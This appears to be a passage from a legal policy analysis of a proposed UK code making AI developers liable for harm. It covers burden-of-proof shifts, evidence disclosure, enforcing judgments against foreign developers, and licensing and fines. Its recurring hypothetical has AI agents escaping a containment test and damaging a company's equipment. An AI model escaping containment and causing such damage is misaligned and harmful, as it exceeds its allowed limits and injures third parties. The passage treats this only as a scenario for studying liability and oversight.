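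Subsection (3) responds to employment cases such as Sheikholeslami, where the increase was only 2.5%. If a court did the same in the £40 million case, the increase would be £1 million, which would add £350,000 to the value of the claim at the original 35% chance of success.

Unlike the Acas rule, the clause does not let a court reduce an award because of the claimant's conduct. Courts can already reduce damages for a claimant's own carelessness, so a further reduction under the code would penalise the claimant twice. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the UKJT's examples of such carelessness include users who ignore an AI system's warnings or fail to intervene when errors first appear.

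### Getting evidence from the developer

All three clauses depend on proving that the developer broke the code, and a victim usually cannot see what happened inside the developer. The logistics company may know that agents damaged its equipment but not that the developer skipped a test. If it has a 30% chance of finding out, the burden shift makes its claim worth £18.2 million on average, rather than £28 million.

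The code should therefore require records, and the Act should help victims obtain them. The AI Liability Directive would have let someone who had been refused evidence ask a court, before suing, to order its disclosure. They would have needed enough facts to make a claim plausible, and the court would have limited disclosure to what was necessary and protected trade secrets. If a defendant disobeyed a disclosure order during a claim for damages, the court would have presumed the breach of duty that the evidence was meant to prove.

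These disclosure rules covered only AI systems that the EU classed as high-risk, mainly because of their uses, in areas such as recruitment and law enforcement. A general-purpose model in a private test would probably not have qualified. The new Product Liability Directive, which EUR-Lex's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) sets out, also provides for disclosure, but only for claims on behalf of individuals. The logistics company could use neither, so Britain would need its own rule:

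> If a covered developer fails to keep a record that the code requires, or disobeys a court order to disclose it, the court must presume that the record would have shown a breach of the provision it relates to, unless the developer proves otherwise.

This rule would also reduce the incentive to leave bad news unrecorded, because a developer that kept no record of its containment test would be in the same position as one that skipped the test.

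Records can also help with causation. A&O Shearman says the UKJT suggested simulations that compare different inputs or safeguards. In the containment case, an expert could rerun the experiment with the missing test and see whether the test would have revealed the weakness. This works only if the developer has kept that version of the model and the settings of the test environment, so the code should require developers to keep both for several years.

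The company may also not know which developer to ask. A disclosure rule does not solve that problem, so developers would need to report escapes to a regulator that could tell the victims.

### Courts with little expertise and few cases

Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that judges and juries may lack the technical knowledge to decide whether a developer took reasonable care. Expert witnesses may not solve this, because many leading researchers have close professional and social ties to the developers.

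A precise code makes the judge's task easier, because whether a developer ran a particular test is a factual question that a judge can answer from emails and logs. But if the developer says that its own method was just as good, the judge has to assess the technology. If the experts leave the judge unsure, the burden of proof settles the case. Parliament could let the court ask the regulator for a technical opinion, which both sides could challenge. It could also require experts to disclose their links to developers.

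The shortage of cases is harder to fix. Employment tribunals interpret the Acas Code regularly, but courts might issue only a handful of judgments on an AI code in a decade. Most tort claims settle, and by the time a court decides one that doesn't, the developer may have stopped using the methods in dispute.

A detailed code reduces the need for court judgments, because developers can read what it requires. The regulator can also improve the code after near misses, without waiting for someone to suffer a loss and sue. Detail and revision would not help much with phrases such as "unreasonably" or "just and equitable", which get much of their meaning from decided cases. The award adjustment depends most on these phrases, so developers would find it the hardest of the three designs to predict.

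### Developers abroad

An English court can deal with Google DeepMind, which is based in London, much like any other British company. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in California, so a victim might need a court there to enforce an English judgment.

The main treaty on enforcing judgments abroad, the Hague Judgments Convention, would not help because the United States has signed it but it is not in force there. Morrison Foerster's *The Hague Judgments Convention Enters into Force in the UK* reports that the Convention has applied in Britain since 1 July 2025 and makes English judgments easier to enforce in Ukraine, Uruguay and every EU country except Denmark.

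HCCH's *Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Judgments* (2019) has gaps even where it applies. One of its grounds for enforcing a judgment about injury or damage to tangible property is that the act directly causing the harm took place in the country that gave the judgment. If a French developer skipped a test in Paris and its AI agents damaged equipment in Manchester, an English judgment would probably not meet that condition. The victim would need another ground, such as the developer having defended the case in England without contesting the court's jurisdiction.

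According to Public.Law's *Code of Civil Procedure section 1717*, California courts will not reject a foreign judgment for lack of jurisdiction over the defendant if the claim arose from business the defendant did through an office in the foreign country. A London sales office probably would not satisfy this if the developer ran the test in San Francisco. But that objection also fails if the defendant agreed beforehand to submit to the foreign court on the subject of the dispute.

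Britain could therefore require any developer that sells in Britain to accept the jurisdiction of English courts over harm its models cause, and to appoint a British representative with enough insurance to pay claims. The Product Liability Directive similarly makes a foreign manufacturer's importer or authorised representative in the EU liable alongside the manufacturer. These conditions would not apply to a developer that did no business in Britain, and some developers might choose not to sell there because of them.

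The choice of design also affects how much of a judgment can be enforced abroad. Public.Law's *Code of Civil Procedure section 1715* excludes "a fine or other penalty" from California's law on recognising foreign judgments, and the Hague Convention lets courts refuse damages that do not compensate for actual loss. A 25% increase is partly punitive, so the logistics company might recover its £40 million but not the extra £10 million. Evidential effect and the burden shift avoid this problem because they help the claimant win ordinary compensation.

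### Developers with better methods

A burden shift could discourage developers from improving on the code. Suppose a developer invents a new way to isolate agents. If it follows the code, there is a 2% chance of an escape that causes £40 million of damage, and the victim has a 15% chance of winning, so the expected cost is £120,000. If it uses the new method, it might fail to convince a judge that the method was good enough, so the victim's chance of winning rises to 17.5%.

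If the new method cuts the chance of an escape from 2% to 1%, the expected cost falls to £70,000, and the developer has good reason to use it. If the method cuts the chance only to 1.8%, the expected cost is £126,000, and the developer would do better to follow the code, even though the new method is safer. A burden shift with an exception for equivalent means can therefore discourage small improvements while still strongly encouraging large ones.

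The regulator could reduce this problem by reviewing new methods in advance. A developer could then use an approval to help meet its burden of proof. The approval should lapse if later tests reveal a weakness in the method. It should not be conclusive proof, because that would give developers a safe harbour. A code with evidential effect would deter new methods less, because the developer would never have to prove that its method was reasonable.

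### Licensing, inspection and direct fines

Licensing, inspection and fines can take effect before anyone is hurt. A licence could require the developer to show a regulator the results of its containment test before giving agents hacking tools. An inspector could find that the developer had skipped the test and stop the experiment, and the regulator could fine the developer even if no agent escaped.

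Suppose the test costs £450,000, including the delay, and would eliminate a 2% chance of a £40 million accident. The test is worth running, because it prevents £800,000 of expected harm. Without a code, a developer that skips it faces expected damages of £280,000. A 25% increase in the award would raise this to £350,000, and evidential effect would raise it to £400,000, so skipping the test would still be cheaper. Of the three designs, only the burden shift, which raises the figure to £560,000, makes running the test cheaper. A £5 million fine with a 10% chance of detection would also be enough, because it adds £500,000 to the expected cost of skipping the test.

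The threat of damages is also a weak deterrent for a developer that wrongly believes its models are safe. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that the companies most eager to release models may be those that most underestimate the danger. An overconfident company would expect few claims, but it would have to meet a licence condition whatever it believed. Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over liability if they could have only one.

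A liability-based code could still let victims recover damages, whereas fines do not usually compensate them. Victims and their insurers may also discover breaches that an inspector missed, and they can sue even if the regulator is too close to the industry to act. Van der Merwe and colleagues think companies would find it harder to influence many separate courts than a single agency, although wealthy companies might still try to influence both.

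The two systems would work better together if regulators shared what they found. An inspection report that recorded a skipped test could give the logistics company much of the evidence it lacks, provided the regulator removed details that would help attackers. A licence could require developers to keep the necessary records, buy insurance and accept the jurisdiction of English courts.

The Act would also need to prevent a licence from being a defence in itself, because a regulator might approve a test environment without knowing about a flaw the developer had already found. If the developer had already paid a fine for the same breach, the court should consider that fine before increasing the victim's award, much as employment tribunals check for double counting. The fine should not reduce the victim's basic compensation.
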